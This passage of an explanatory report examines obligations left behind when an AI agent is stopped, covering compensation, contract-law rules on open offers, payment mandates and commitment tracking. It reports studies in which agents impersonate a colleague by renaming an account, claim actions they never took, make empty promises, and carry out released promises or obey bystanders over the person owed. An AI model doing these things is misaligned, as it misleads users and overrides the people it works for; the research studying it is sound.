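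Zhai and colleagues do report results for compensation, although only with simulated tools. They compared their selective rollback, which undoes or compensates for work back to the first conflicting action, with an agent that simply added the new wishes to its instructions and carried on. These are the average quality scores, from 1 to 5, with DeepSeek-V3:

| What the user did partway through | Compensated, then continued | Continued without compensating |
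|---|---|---|
| Added a requirement | 3.60 | 3.63 |
| Narrowed the request | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Replaced one requirement with another | 2.93 | 2.72 |
| Revoked a requirement | 2.94 | 2.80 |
| Changed the priorities | 3.11 | 2.93 |

Compensation helped a lot when the user narrowed the request, only a little when the user replaced or revoked a requirement or changed the priorities, and not at all when the user added a requirement. Revoking a requirement is the change most like a stop, and compensation improved the score there by just 0.14 points. Across all the changes, the gain was about 0.3 points with DeepSeek-V3, 0.18 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.03 with GPT-4o-mini. These are older models, and current ones may repair their work better. The scores also don't measure how a real recipient would have reacted to a correction.

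The experiment also provides little evidence about undoing several steps in a row, because the selective rollback made fewer than one undoing call per run on average. The published algorithm goes through the log forwards from the earliest conflict, whereas a saga works backwards. It also compensates for every later compensable action, even those that don't conflict with the new wishes. An agent that followed it literally could cancel the workshop's room before telling anyone, then send corrections to emails that had no errors. A designer who borrows the idea should reverse the order and check whether each action conflicts before compensating for it.

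To undo the right thing, someone must also know what the agent did. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something flagged a problem in 31%, but no response removed the faulty state. Restoring the agent's own state to an earlier point would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

In one reported case, an agent in a simulated software company needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague and then waited 81 turns for an answer. A proper clean-up would restore the account's name and tell the colleague to ignore the message. Someone reading the agent's notes would not have known to do either, because the agent believed it had asked Alex. Whoever prepares corrections should take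 the list of recipients from the mail server, not from the agent's own report.

### When a correction does more harm than silence

A correction is worth sending if the loss it prevents for the average reader is greater than the trouble of reading it. Suppose the invitation names the wrong building, 70% of readers would go there and lose 15 minutes each, and a correction would reach 80% of them in time. The correction saves an average of $0.7 \times 0.8 \times 15 = 8.4$ minutes per reader and takes perhaps one minute to read, so the group should send it. If the invitation misspells the speaker's job title, readers lose nothing, and the group can fix the spelling in its next planned email, though the speaker may still deserve an apology.

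This comparison changes if the group can write to only the people affected. If just the vegetarians got the wrong menu, the other readers don't need to hear about it. The number of recipients doesn't affect the comparison, because both sides grow with it.

Corrections can also draw attention to something readers would have missed. If the invitation disclosed the speaker's private phone number, asking 28 people to delete it shows them all where to find it. The group should tell the speaker first, because she can change or block the number and may have a view on what to tell the others. If the group then writes to the readers, it shouldn't repeat the number. When a disclosure puts someone in danger, acting quickly will usually matter more than avoiding attention.

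A hasty correction may itself be wrong. If the group knows that 14 May is off but hasn't chosen another date, it shouldn't guess, because a second correction would leave people unsure which email to believe. But if it waits until it has a new date, people may book travel in the meantime. A short message asking them not to book yet avoids both problems.

Some people on the list may not have received the original, such as person 29, whose invitation might not have been sent before a crash. "Please ignore our last email" would confuse them. A correction such as "The workshop planned for 14 May is cancelled" makes sense with or without the invitation.

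Correcting an error in an offer needs particular care, because the correction may also count as withdrawing the offer. The group should decide what it wants to happen to the offer before sending anything.

Whether to automate corrections is a separate decision, because a correction is a new outbound message and needs its own approval. An agent that sends 28 apologies after its user presses Stop creates 28 more orphaned effects. The agent can draft a correction with each counter-step while it is still working. A person can then check the facts, put the change in the subject line and send the correction in the same email thread as the invitation, so anyone who searches for the old message also finds the new one.

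## Offers left open in unfinished negotiations

On Monday the workshop agent emailed the caterer an offer to buy 40 lunches for 14 May at £18 each, £720 in total. An offer lets the other side make a contract by accepting it, and the caterer can still do so after the agent stops on Wednesday. Under US common law an offer ends if the person who made it dies, but the group made this offer, and the group still exists. If the caterer emails "yes" at ten on Wednesday night, the group has probably bought 40 lunches, and the acceptance may be in a mailbox that only the agent read.

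### How an offer ends

A rejection ends an offer, and so does a counter-offer. If the caterer answers the group's offer of £18 a head with "£20 a head", it can no longer accept £18 unless the group renews the offer. The £20 is now the caterer's offer, and the group can usually ignore it, because silence alone doesn't normally count as acceptance. Merely asking whether the group could pay £20 leaves the original offer open.

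Otherwise the offer stays open until it lapses or the group revokes it. The rules for this differ between legal systems, and the table compares US common law with Articles 15 to 18 of the UN sales convention (the CISG, 1980) and sections 145 to 148 of the German Civil Code. Under the German code, an offer normally binds whoever makes it.

| | US common law | UN sales convention | German Civil Code |
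|---|---|---|---|
| When an offer lapses if it names no date | After a reasonable time | After a reasonable time; at once if spoken, unless circumstances suggest otherwise | Once the sender can no longer expect a reply in the ordinary course; at once if spoken |
| Whether the sender can revoke it | Yes, with some exceptions | Yes, unless it indicates that it is irrevocable or the recipient reasonably relied on it as irrevocable | No, unless the sender excluded being bound |
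| When a revocation must arrive | Before acceptance | Before the recipient dispatches an acceptance | No later than the offer itself |
| When a posted acceptance takes effect | On posting | On arrival | On arrival |

The convention covers sales of goods between businesses in different countries, but not contracts in which the supplier mainly provides labour or services. It could apply to an order for 40 conference bags from a factory abroad, but probably not to a catered lunch.

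The reasonable time for an offer to stay open depends on the deal. An offer to buy shares may lapse within minutes, while one for a lunch several weeks away may last a week or more. A colleague who finds the offer on Wednesday therefore can't assume that it has lapsed just because two days have passed without a reply.

Even a lapsed offer can become binding if nobody reads the mailbox. Under both the convention (Article 21) and the German code (section 149), an acceptance that arrives late only because of a delay in transmission can count as on time unless the recipient objects promptly, and after an agent stops there may be nobody to object.

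### Offers that the principal can't take back

Under US common law, the group can revoke its offer even if the agent wrote "we will keep this open until Friday", unless the caterer gave something in return for that promise. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in the US, makes an exception in section 2-205. If a merchant offers in a signed writing to buy or sell goods and assures the other side that the offer will stay open, the merchant can't revoke it for the time stated, or for a reasonable time if none is stated, up to three months in either case. An email can count as a signed writing, so an agent can make its principal's offer irrevocable with one friendly sentence. Whether the section covers the lunch depends on whether the group counts as a merchant and whether the deal is mainly for food or for service.

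Reliance can also make an offer irrevocable. In *Drennan v. Star Paving* (1958), a California building contractor used a paving subcontractor's bid of $7,131.60 to calculate its own bid for a school. The contractor won the job, but before it could accept the paving bid, the subcontractor said the price was a mistake. The contractor had to pay another firm $10,948.60, and the court ordered the subcontractor to pay the difference of $3,817. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a later summary of US contract law, states the rule more generally. If the sender should have expected an offer to cause substantial reliance before acceptance, and it does, the offer is binding to the extent necessary to avoid injustice.

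If the caterer turned away another customer on Tuesday, it would have a harder case to make than Drennan did, because it could have protected itself by replying "yes". Drennan couldn't sensibly accept the paving bid before winning the school job. The caterer would have a better case if the agent had asked it to hold the date while the group decided.

### The dates in Byrne v Van Tienhoven

An English case from 1880 shows what happens when a withdrawal and an acceptance cross. Van Tienhoven, a firm in Cardiff, offered 1,000 boxes of tinplate to Byrne in New York and then changed its mind because prices had risen. These are the dates, as Australian Contract Law's *Byrne v Van Tienhoven* sets them out, with their legal effect:

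| Date in 1879 | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October | Van Tienhoven wrote to Byrne with the offer | None until it arrived |
| 8 October | Van Tienhoven posted a letter revoking the offer | None until it arrived |
| 11 October | Byrne received the offer and telegraphed an acceptance | Contract |
| 20 October | Byrne received the revocation | Too late |

Van Tienhoven had wanted to withdraw the offer for at least three days when Byrne accepted it, but the court held that there was a contract because a revocation takes effect only when it reaches the other side. An acceptance, however, is complete on posting if the parties would have expected a reply by post, a rule that O'Shea and Skeahan (1997) trace to *Adams v Lindsell* in 1818. The judge in *Byrne* pointed out that if posting a revocation were enough, nobody who accepted an offer by post could rely on the contract until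 they had waited long enough to be sure that no withdrawal was on its way.

So the group's decision on Wednesday afternoon to cancel the catering offer has no effect by itself. If the caterer accepts at ten that night and the withdrawal arrives at nine on Thursday morning, there is a contract in all three systems. If the withdrawal arrives at nine and the caterer accepts an hour later, there is normally no contract at common law, but under the German code the acceptance would still count, provided it came within the usual time for a reply and the group hadn't excluded being bound by the offer.

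Email shortens the gap but makes it less clear which rule applies. English courts have treated telex, an older system for sending typed messages almost instantly, like a conversation. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 1 Interactive key cases* summarises a telex case in which the acceptance took effect where and when it was received. Email may well follow the same rule, but a cautious group should assume that the caterer's "yes" counts from the moment it was sent.

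A message can take effect before anyone reads it. In *The Brimnes* (1974), the English Court of Appeal held that a telex withdrawing a ship from a charter took effect when it arrived during office hours, although nobody noticed it until the next day. By the same reasoning, an acceptance could take effect when it reaches the agent's abandoned mailbox. A colleague should therefore check that mailbox, including the spam folder, before withdrawing an offer. If the caterer hasn't accepted, a phone call is the fastest way to withdraw, and an immediate follow-up email provides a record.

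The group may also decide to let the offer stand if the agent crashed but the workshop is going ahead, because the group will still need lunch.

### Who is bound by an AI agent's offer

Arguing that no human ever saw the offer would probably not help the group in most of the United States. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which 49 states have enacted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without review by an individual. Under the Act, two such programs can make a contract even if nobody knew about their actions or the resulting terms. A program and a person can also make a contract. The Act's official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool of whoever uses it.

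Errors are harder to deal with. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood read section 10 of the Act as allowing customers to reverse a purchase by their own shopping agent if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error. The section's wording seems narrower, protecting only an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another person's electronic agent. A self-employed caterer who typed 400 lunches instead of 40 into the agent's booking form might be able to use it, if the form offered no chance to check the number. The caterer would also have to report the mistake promptly and not keep any benefit from it. The research group probably couldn't use the section, because its own agent made the offer. Stern and Greenwood describe the effect of these provisions as largely untested.

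The group could still rely on the ordinary law of mistake. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a party can escape a contract if it was mistaken about a basic assumption, the mistake hurts it materially, and it didn't bear the risk of that mistake. The other party must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. If the agent wrote £81 instead of £18, a caterer who normally charges £18 had reason to know, but probably wouldn't have if the agent wrote £22. A court could also find that anyone who lets a language model make offers takes the risk of such mistakes.

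The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) reaches a similar position. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, wrote it as a template for national laws, and it has no legal force until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to whatever procedure the parties agreed on, or, if they agreed on none, to the person who uses the system to take that action. An unexpected result alone doesn't prevent attribution. UNCITRAL's guide to the law lists factors for identifying that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. All three point to the research group rather than the company that trained the model.

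Article 8, which is optional, protects the principal from some unexpected actions by its agent. The caterer can't rely on the agent's offer if both the group could not reasonably have expected it and the caterer knew, or should have known, that the group didn't expect it. This would help the group if the agent offered £1,800 a head, but it would do little if a worker thread sent an offer after someone pressed Stop, because the caterer would have no reason to suspect anything. A court might also find that the group should have expected such a late action, since common agent frameworks allow them.

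Courts have already dealt with simpler programs. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a Singapore currency exchange led one trader's program to sell ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to do so. To decide whether the trader had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew, since the program did only what the programmer had written it to do. That test fits a language model less well, because nobody wrote a rule that produced the £18. UNCITRAL considered adding guidance on a party's state of mind to its model law, but left the matter to judges.

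Much of the recent guidance consists of model laws and rules. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a model law meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer laws, including its law on automated contracting. In April 2025, the European Law Institute, an association that drafts proposals for European law, adopted model rules on "digital assistants" that make contracts for consumers. According to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 6 relies on the consumer either confirming or objecting, and Article 22 limits when the assistant's actions count as the consumer's own.

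The choice in Article 6 determines what happens to a contract if the assistant crashes and the consumer says nothing. If the contract needs the consumer's confirmation, it doesn't form. If the consumer has to object, it goes ahead, even though the assistant may never have passed on the question. The rules cover only consumers, so they wouldn't help the research group even if a legislature adopted them, but a designer can still copy the confirmation model.

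### Authority that outlasts the agent

Withdrawing the agent's authority doesn't withdraw an offer it has already made, and it may not stop the agent from making new offers that bind the group. Section 3.11 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US agency law, says that ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority. Apparent authority lasts until the other side can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still acts for the principal.

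In March the head of the group tells the caterer that Sam, a human assistant, arranges the group's catering. She dismisses Sam on a Wednesday, and on Thursday Sam, out of spite or confusion, accepts the caterer's price of £20 a head for 40 people. Under the rule, the group owes the caterer £800 because the caterer had not heard about the dismissal.

The caterer's belief has to come from something the principal did. *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, says that apparent agency can never arise solely from the alleged agent's acts. Sam's claim to be in charge of catering wouldn't be enough, but the head's email in March would.

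Strictly, none of this applies to the workshop agent, because the Restatement defines an agent as a person who consents to act for another, and software is not a legal person. Its commentary treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. UNCITRAL calls automated systems tools without a will or legal personality, although its guide adds that the model law does not displace agency law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its website's chatbot gave a wrong answer about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for the answer.

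If the agent is a tool, its late email is a message from the group, and the caterer can usually rely on what it says. The result is likely to be the same as with Sam, but the reasoning is shorter. The analogy still helps in deciding how such a belief ends. If the head introduced the agent to the caterer, she should tell the caterer when it stops. An automatic reply from the agent's address also helps, but it only reaches people who write to that address.

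Agency law applies directly to the humans involved. A colleague who takes over the negotiation can bind the group through actual or apparent authority, so the group should decide on Wednesday who may accept a price.

### Offers that close without the agent

The simplest remedy is to put an expiry time in the text of every offer: "This offer lapses at noon on Wednesday, 22 April." The offer then lapses even if no software is running. A shorter expiry period also means fewer offers are open when the agent stops. If an agent makes $\lambda$ offers a day and each stays open for $E$ days, at most about $\lambda E$ offers are open when it stops. At six offers a day, the limit is about 84 with a two-week expiry and 12 with a two-day expiry. However, a busy caterer may miss a short deadline.

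Outside the common law, setting an expiry time can prevent the sender from withdrawing the offer before then. Under Article 16 of the UN sales convention, a fixed time for acceptance can indicate that the offer is irrevocable until that time, though lawyers disagree about how readily to read it that way. Under the German code, the sender is normally bound for the whole period. The agent should therefore write something like "This offer lapses at noon on Wednesday, and we may withdraw it at any time before you accept." The standard German word for offers without commitment is *freibleibend*, but its exact effect depends on the context.

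A second remedy is to make no offer. If the agent writes "We are considering £18 a head, subject to written confirmation by Dr Patel", the caterer's "yes" doesn't create a contract. Dr Patel has to confirm first, so if the agent stops before asking her, the group isn't bound. But if the agent regularly writes "subject to confirmation" and then treats every "yes" as final, a caterer could argue that the words meant nothing. The caterer is also less likely to keep the date free for a group that hasn't committed.

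A short expiry is probably enough for a £720 lunch, but confirmation seems worth the delay for something that would hurt the group if it went wrong, such as booking the venue.

### Expiring permissions to pay

When an agent buys from an online shop, the shop usually sets the terms and the agent accepts them. If the agent stops before finishing, it then leaves behind a permission to pay rather than an open offer. Two protocols for such purchases limit how long that permission lasts.

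In April 2026, Google donated its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards (PPC Land, 2026). In version 0.2, a user who won't be present for the purchase signs an "open mandate", which sets conditions such as the item, the permitted shops and the budget. When the agent finds a match, it signs a "closed mandate" for that one purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends giving open mandates the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task. A sample mandate for a pair of gold trainers in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lasts one hour.

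If the shopping agent crashes ten minutes in, a sub-agent or restarted copy with the same signing key might still complete the purchase during the remaining 50 minutes. The short lifetime is only a recommendation, so this risk could last up to a month if a developer sets the lifetime that long.

AP2 also forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one. This prevents one instruction from producing two purchases, but if a receipt is lost, a restarted agent must ask the shop whether the first purchase succeeded before trying again. A shop can also send an error that requires the user to approve the purchase in person. If the user has gone, the purchase fails, which is the safer outcome.

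The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe developed, gives the agent a payment token limited by amount, currency, shop and expiry time. It also has a command for cancelling a checkout session. Someone has to send that command, so after a crash, preventing an unwanted purchase depends more on the token expiring. In spring 2026, Stripe's documentation listed the 17 April version of the protocol as the latest.

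Sellers can also limit how long their offers stand. In an earlier AP2 format, documented in docs.rs' *a2a-ap2 0.3.1*, the shop's cart includes an expiry time, so both sides can tell when the price is no longer valid. The workshop agent's email to the caterer has no such field, and neither protocol would end the offer, so an agent that negotiates by email has to state the expiry in the message itself.

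### Paying to withdraw

All these remedies apply before there is a contract. In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, Sandholm and Lesser (2001) studied contracts that either side can later leave by paying a penalty agreed at the start. They had in mind automated negotiators, which may find a better deal after committing to a worse one.

Say the lunch is worth £950 to the group if the workshop takes place and nothing if it doesn't, and the chance that it takes place is 70%. The price is £720, and the caterer's costs are £500. With a fully binding contract, the group's expected gain is

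$$0.7 \times 950 - 720 = -55$$

so it shouldn't sign. Now let either side withdraw for £100, before the caterer has bought any food. If the group withdraws whenever the workshop is off, its expected gain becomes

$$0.7 \times (950 - 720) - 0.3 \times 100 = 131$$

The caterer expects $0.7 \times 220 + 0.3 \times 100 = 184$. Both are better off than with no deal, which is what the binding contract would have led to.

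The caterer may also want to withdraw. A seller gains by withdrawing if $\breve{b} - b > \rho$, where $\rho$ is the contract price, $b$ is the seller's penalty and $\breve{b}$ is what another customer would pay for the same work. If another customer offers the caterer £900 for the same day, the caterer would have £800 left after paying the £100 penalty, which is £80 more than the contract price of £720.

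The difficulty is that each side may wait for the other to withdraw first. If the group leaves, the caterer is free to take the £900 job *and* collects £100. Here is the caterer's profit if both sides must decide by the same deadline without knowing the other's choice, and the two penalties cancel out when both withdraw:

| | Group withdraws | Group stays |
|---|---|---|
| Caterer withdraws | £400 | £300 |
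| Caterer stays | £500 | £220 |

The caterer gains £100 by waiting if the group withdraws and loses £80 if it doesn't, so waiting is better if the caterer puts the chance that the group will withdraw above 44%. By the same reasoning, if the workshop is off, the group should withdraw unless it is more than 86% sure that the caterer will. If both are too optimistic and neither withdraws, the caterer makes 40 lunches that nobody eats and misses the better job. Together they end up £900 worse off than if either had withdrawn.

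Sandholm and Lesser assumed that both sides would behave this way and found that each withdraws less often than would be best for the two of them together. The contracts can still make deals possible that full commitment rules out. This result assumes that both sides calculate well and have a fair idea of each other's alternatives, which a small caterer may not be able to do.

A penalty that rises over time discourages waiting. The contract might charge £50 to withdraw before 1 May, £100 before 10 May and the full £720 after that. Common-law courts may refuse to enforce a penalty for breach that is out of proportion to the loss, so it is usually safer to word the charge as a fee for using an agreed right to cancel.

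Rising cancellation fees are hard on a principal whose agent has stopped without anyone noticing. The group could miss both deadlines without deciding anything, and then owe £720 for a lunch it could have cancelled for £50. An agent that signs such a contract should enter the fees and dates that same day in a calendar that a person reads.

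## Promises the agent has made and who may cancel them

Unlike the caterer, the speaker has no offer to accept. The workshop agent promised to confirm her travel by Friday, and she may be delaying booking her own train because of that. Even if no court would enforce the promise, somebody has to decide on Wednesday evening whether it still stands and who could cancel it.

### The life cycle of a commitment

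Computer scientists who study how programs cooperate have worked out a fairly exact account of promises. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, defined a commitment as a relation between three parties and a condition:

$$C(x, y, G, p)$$

The debtor $x$ has committed to the creditor $y$ to bring about $p$. The context $G$ is a group that contains both, and its rules settle any dispute. In Singh's account, debtors and creditors can be groups as well as individuals, so the research group can itself be a debtor.

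A later version, in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* (Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh, 2013), drops the context and splits the condition into an antecedent and a consequent. The debtor must bring about the consequent once the antecedent holds. In "If the caterer accepts, we will serve lunch", the antecedent is the caterer's acceptance. The promise to the speaker has no antecedent, so it has been in full force since the agent sent the email.

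Singh lists six things that can happen to a commitment:

| Operation | Effect | Who can do it | In the speaker's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | The commitment begins | Usually the debtor | The agent sends its email |
| Discharge | The debtor has done what it promised | The debtor | Someone confirms her travel |
| Cancel | The debtor revokes it, within any agreed rules | The debtor | The group tells her it won't arrange travel |
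| Release | The debtor no longer owes anything | The creditor or the context | She says she will drive |
| Delegate | Someone else becomes the debtor | The new debtor or the context | A travel office takes over |
| Assign | Someone else becomes the creditor | The creditor, if authorised, or the context | Her co-author will speak instead and needs the travel |

Under Meneguzzi and colleagues' rules, a debtor who cancels a commitment before its antecedent holds only terminates it, but one who cancels afterwards violates it. A release by the creditor also ends the commitment and never counts as a violation. The group could therefore withdraw its conditional promise of lunch today without violating it, but withdrawing its promise to the speaker would be a violation.

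A commitment can also be violated without anyone doing anything. *Tosca* (2017) uses a language called Cupid, which computes the state of each commitment from recorded messages and their times. In its example, a merchant quotes a price and the customer has ten units of time to pay. If the customer doesn't pay, the commitment expires and the merchant owes nothing. If the customer pays and the merchant doesn't ship within five units, the commitment is violated. By the same logic, the promise to the speaker is open on Wednesday and broken at the end of Friday, even if every computer involved is switched off.

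Stopping the agent is not one of the six operations on commitments. Meneguzzi and colleagues give an agent's goals a separate life cycle, in which the agent can drop a goal at any time. A stop may end the agent's pursuit of the travel booking, but the commitment stays open. It also stays open if the agent's notes are deleted, because Singh evaluates commitments by what happens in the world, not by what any agent believes.

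*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) has a longer list of nine statuses and keeps "cancelled", "released", "expired" and "violated" separate. None of the status changes it describes happens just because an agent shuts down. It marks a commitment as "violated" only after someone has verified the failure, and an unresolved commitment becomes "expired" when its deadline passes. In Cupid, "expired" means that the debtor never came to owe anything, but here it can also describe a broken promise that nobody checked. A group that merges records from two such systems should therefore check what "expired" means in each record.

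### Whether the principal inherits the promise

If the agent is a tool, as most of the law on automated contracts assumes, the research group was bound by the promise from the beginning and did not inherit it from the agent, which only wrote the email. This also seems right morally, because the group chose to have software write to the speaker in its name, and she had no reason to think the promise would end when the program stopped.

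Even if the agent itself made the promise, the group can hardly disown the arrangements, because it gave the agent the job of dealing with speakers and benefits from the speaker's coming. Handing the job to someone else doesn't remove the responsibility either. According to lecture slides for Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, a debtor who delegates a commitment "remains ultimately responsible" for it. If a colleague takes over the travel arrangements on Wednesday and forgets them, the speaker can still complain to the group.

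The case for keeping a promise is weaker when the group would never have approved it. Suppose the agent promised her a first-class flight for a trip that takes two hours by train. She should probably have suspected a mistake, and the group may not owe her the flight. It still owes her a quick answer, since she can't make other plans until she knows.

### Promises that were empty from the start

Some promises fail before anyone stops anything. If a chatbot without a scheduler writes "I will remind you tomorrow", no reminder will come, because the program won't run again until the user writes to it. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or set-up can carry it out. They distinguish three types of failure:

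- Capability: the agent has no means of doing the thing at all, as when it promises to email a summary but has no email tool.
- Temporal: the action is due at a time when the agent won't be running, and the agent has no way to schedule it.
- Agentive: the promise depends on another person ("a colleague will call you back"), and the agent has no way to ask that person.

A checker can detect all three from a single reply and a list of the agent's tools, without waiting to see whether the reminder arrives.

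Tang and colleagues tested this with 293 requests for later action: 93 for reminders and 50 each for monitoring something, arranging a callback, delivering something later and remembering a fact for the next conversation. They wrote just over half of the requests from templates and took the rest from collections of voice commands and customer-support questions. Each request went to agents in five set-ups. One had no tools, one had basic tools such as a calculator, and the other three had the basic tools plus either a scheduler, a memory or a ticket system for human staff. Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters produced 23,440 responses in all.

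With no tools and no information about their own set-up, these models failed in 45.9% of responses. They made an empty promise in 37.2% and claimed to have done something they hadn't, such as setting a reminder, in 8.7%. Failure rates ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 9B to 59.7% for Ministral 3 14B. A scheduler reduced the average to 14.8%, a ticket system to 23.7% and a memory tool to 28.8%. Each tool mostly fixed the type of failure it was suited to. With a scheduler, time-related failures almost disappeared, but the models still promised to send emails.

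GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in only 4.4% of responses without tools. It usually said that it couldn't do what the user wanted or explained how the user could do it. The same model also judged all the answers, including its own, so the comparison is somewhat uncertain. It was stricter with the small models than human annotators were, but even after removing every disputed failure, Tang and colleagues put the small models' failure rate at 31.5% or more.

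An agent can also have the right tool and not use it. Excluding replies that mainly asked the user for a missing detail, the small models with a scheduler made no tool call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one. For example, they wrote "I'll remind you at 9 am" but never created the reminder. The rate was 8.6% for memory and 2.3% for tickets. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate with a scheduler was 1.2%.

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the small models. The first adds a few plain facts to the instructions, such as "You run only when the user sends a message." The second adds rules, for instance never to promise a later action without scheduling it in the same reply. The third runs the checker on every reply and has the model rewrite the ones that fail. These are the changes in percentage points:

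| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Refusals of feasible requests, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give rules | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Stating the facts takes almost no extra work but didn't help once the agent had a scheduler. The rules made models refuse to set reminders they could have set. Rewriting worked best, though it requires checking every reply and redoing 29% of them. It also doesn't set the missing reminder, so the user is told "I haven't scheduled this", which is better than a false promise but less useful than a reminder.

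These rates come from requests that invite a promise. In a sample of about 49,000 chatbot replies from 2023 and 2024, Tang and colleagues estimate that only about 4 in 10,000 contained an empty promise, because few users asked for anything to happen later. Users make such requests of today's agents far more often.

An agent that runs only when someone writes to it has, in effect, stopped after every reply. If it says "I'll let you know", something outside the conversation has to make that happen, as with the promise to the speaker after Wednesday. The workshop agent's promise wasn't empty when the agent made it, because the agent was still running and could have booked the travel until it was stopped.

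A tool call protects such a promise only if its result outlasts the agent. One of the benchmark's scheduling tools wakes the agent at a chosen time, which would not help the speaker if the group had shut the agent down. A ticket for a human colleague would still help. The benchmark doesn't test promises to outsiders. It covers only promises made to the user and excludes those in emails the agent drafts for the user.

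### Who can release the agent from a promise

A colleague who reads the agent's notes on Wednesday might say "forget the speaker's travel". Whether that settles anything depends on standing, the entitlement to release a particular commitment. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, give standing over a commitment $c$ to three sets of people:

$$\mathrm{Standing}(c) = \{y\} \cup D_c \cup P_c$$

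Here $y$ is the creditor, $D_c$ is anyone the creditor has chosen to decide about this promise, and $P_c$ is anyone the operator's policy allows to release the agent from it. Rank alone doesn't give someone that right. If the agent promised something to a junior employee, an intern the employee chose to decide about the promise can release the agent, but a manager can't unless the policy allows it.

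To test whether models follow this rule, Wei and colleagues scripted a company chat channel. A team member, Alice, asks the shared assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as book a room when the agenda is final. The assistant promises to do it, in the same words every time. Someone later cancels the request, and one or twenty steps after that, a program announces that the condition holds. The test is whether the assistant then acts.

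The cancellation may come from Alice, someone she named, another colleague, her manager or a bot. Some give a direct order, some hint, and some report that Alice has changed her mind. In one variant, Alice cancels and a colleague then says to go ahead after all. Wei and colleagues combined 15 such situations with eight tasks, three wordings and two delays, each with and without an explicit policy on who may cancel. They used 1,080 of the resulting 1,440 episodes for the results and the others for tuning.

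Two opposite errors are possible. The assistant can carry out a promise after someone with standing has released it, or drop one on the word of someone without standing. These are the results without a policy, in percent of the relevant runs:

| Model | Carried out a released promise | Dropped a promise without asking, on the word of someone without standing | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled | Obeyed a bystander's "go ahead after all" |
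|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 | 18 | 8 | 94 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 | 19 | 8 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 61 | 64 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 58 | 36 | 72 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 64 | 31 | 72 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 28 | 17 | 8 |

The smallest Qwen model typically acknowledged the cancellation ("Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday.") and then booked the room a few turns later. The larger Qwen model kept track of what people had said but treated almost any direct order as final, and it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when an ordinary colleague cancelled it. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%, but its average in the table is lower because it usually asked Alice first when a colleague only hinted or a bot posted a notice. Llama dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them, so it was mostly forgetting them.

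Five of the six models also let a bystander revive a promise that Alice had cancelled, and most acted without waiting for the condition to hold. This is the more worrying result for someone handling a stop. If the group has told the agent to drop the speaker's travel because she is driving, a bystander's offhand "let's do it anyway" in the same channel could lead the agent to make a paid booking.

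A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a request largely stopped the larger models from dropping promises just because someone told them to. It did little to stop the smaller models from carrying out promises they had been released from. GPT-6 Luna did this in 49% of runs with the policy, compared with 21% without it.

When the person Alice had named cancelled the request, Alice often didn't find out. Without a policy, the models told her in at most 19% of runs, and neither GPT model ever did. With a policy that required telling her, GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 88% of runs. These figures are upper bounds because the model that judged the messages was more lenient than the human annotator.

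### Why a ledger needs a rule

A written record seems an obvious way to prevent forgetting. Wei and colleagues gave the agents a ledger for recording each promise, whom it was made to and its status, and showed it to them after every message. They told the agents to keep the ledger up to date but not who may release a promise. They left GPT-6.1 Sol out of this test, since it never carried out a released promise even without a ledger.

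| Model | Carried out a released promise: no ledger → ledger | Dropped a promise without standing, beyond ordinary forgetting: no ledger → ledger | Overall accuracy: policy alone → policy and ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 → 6 | 9 → 67 | 44 → 48 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 → 4 | 11 → 55 | 59 → 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 → 24 | −3 → 16 | 35 → 40 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 → 0 | 22 → 31 | 49 → 83 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 → 0 | 33 → 48 | 63 → 73 |

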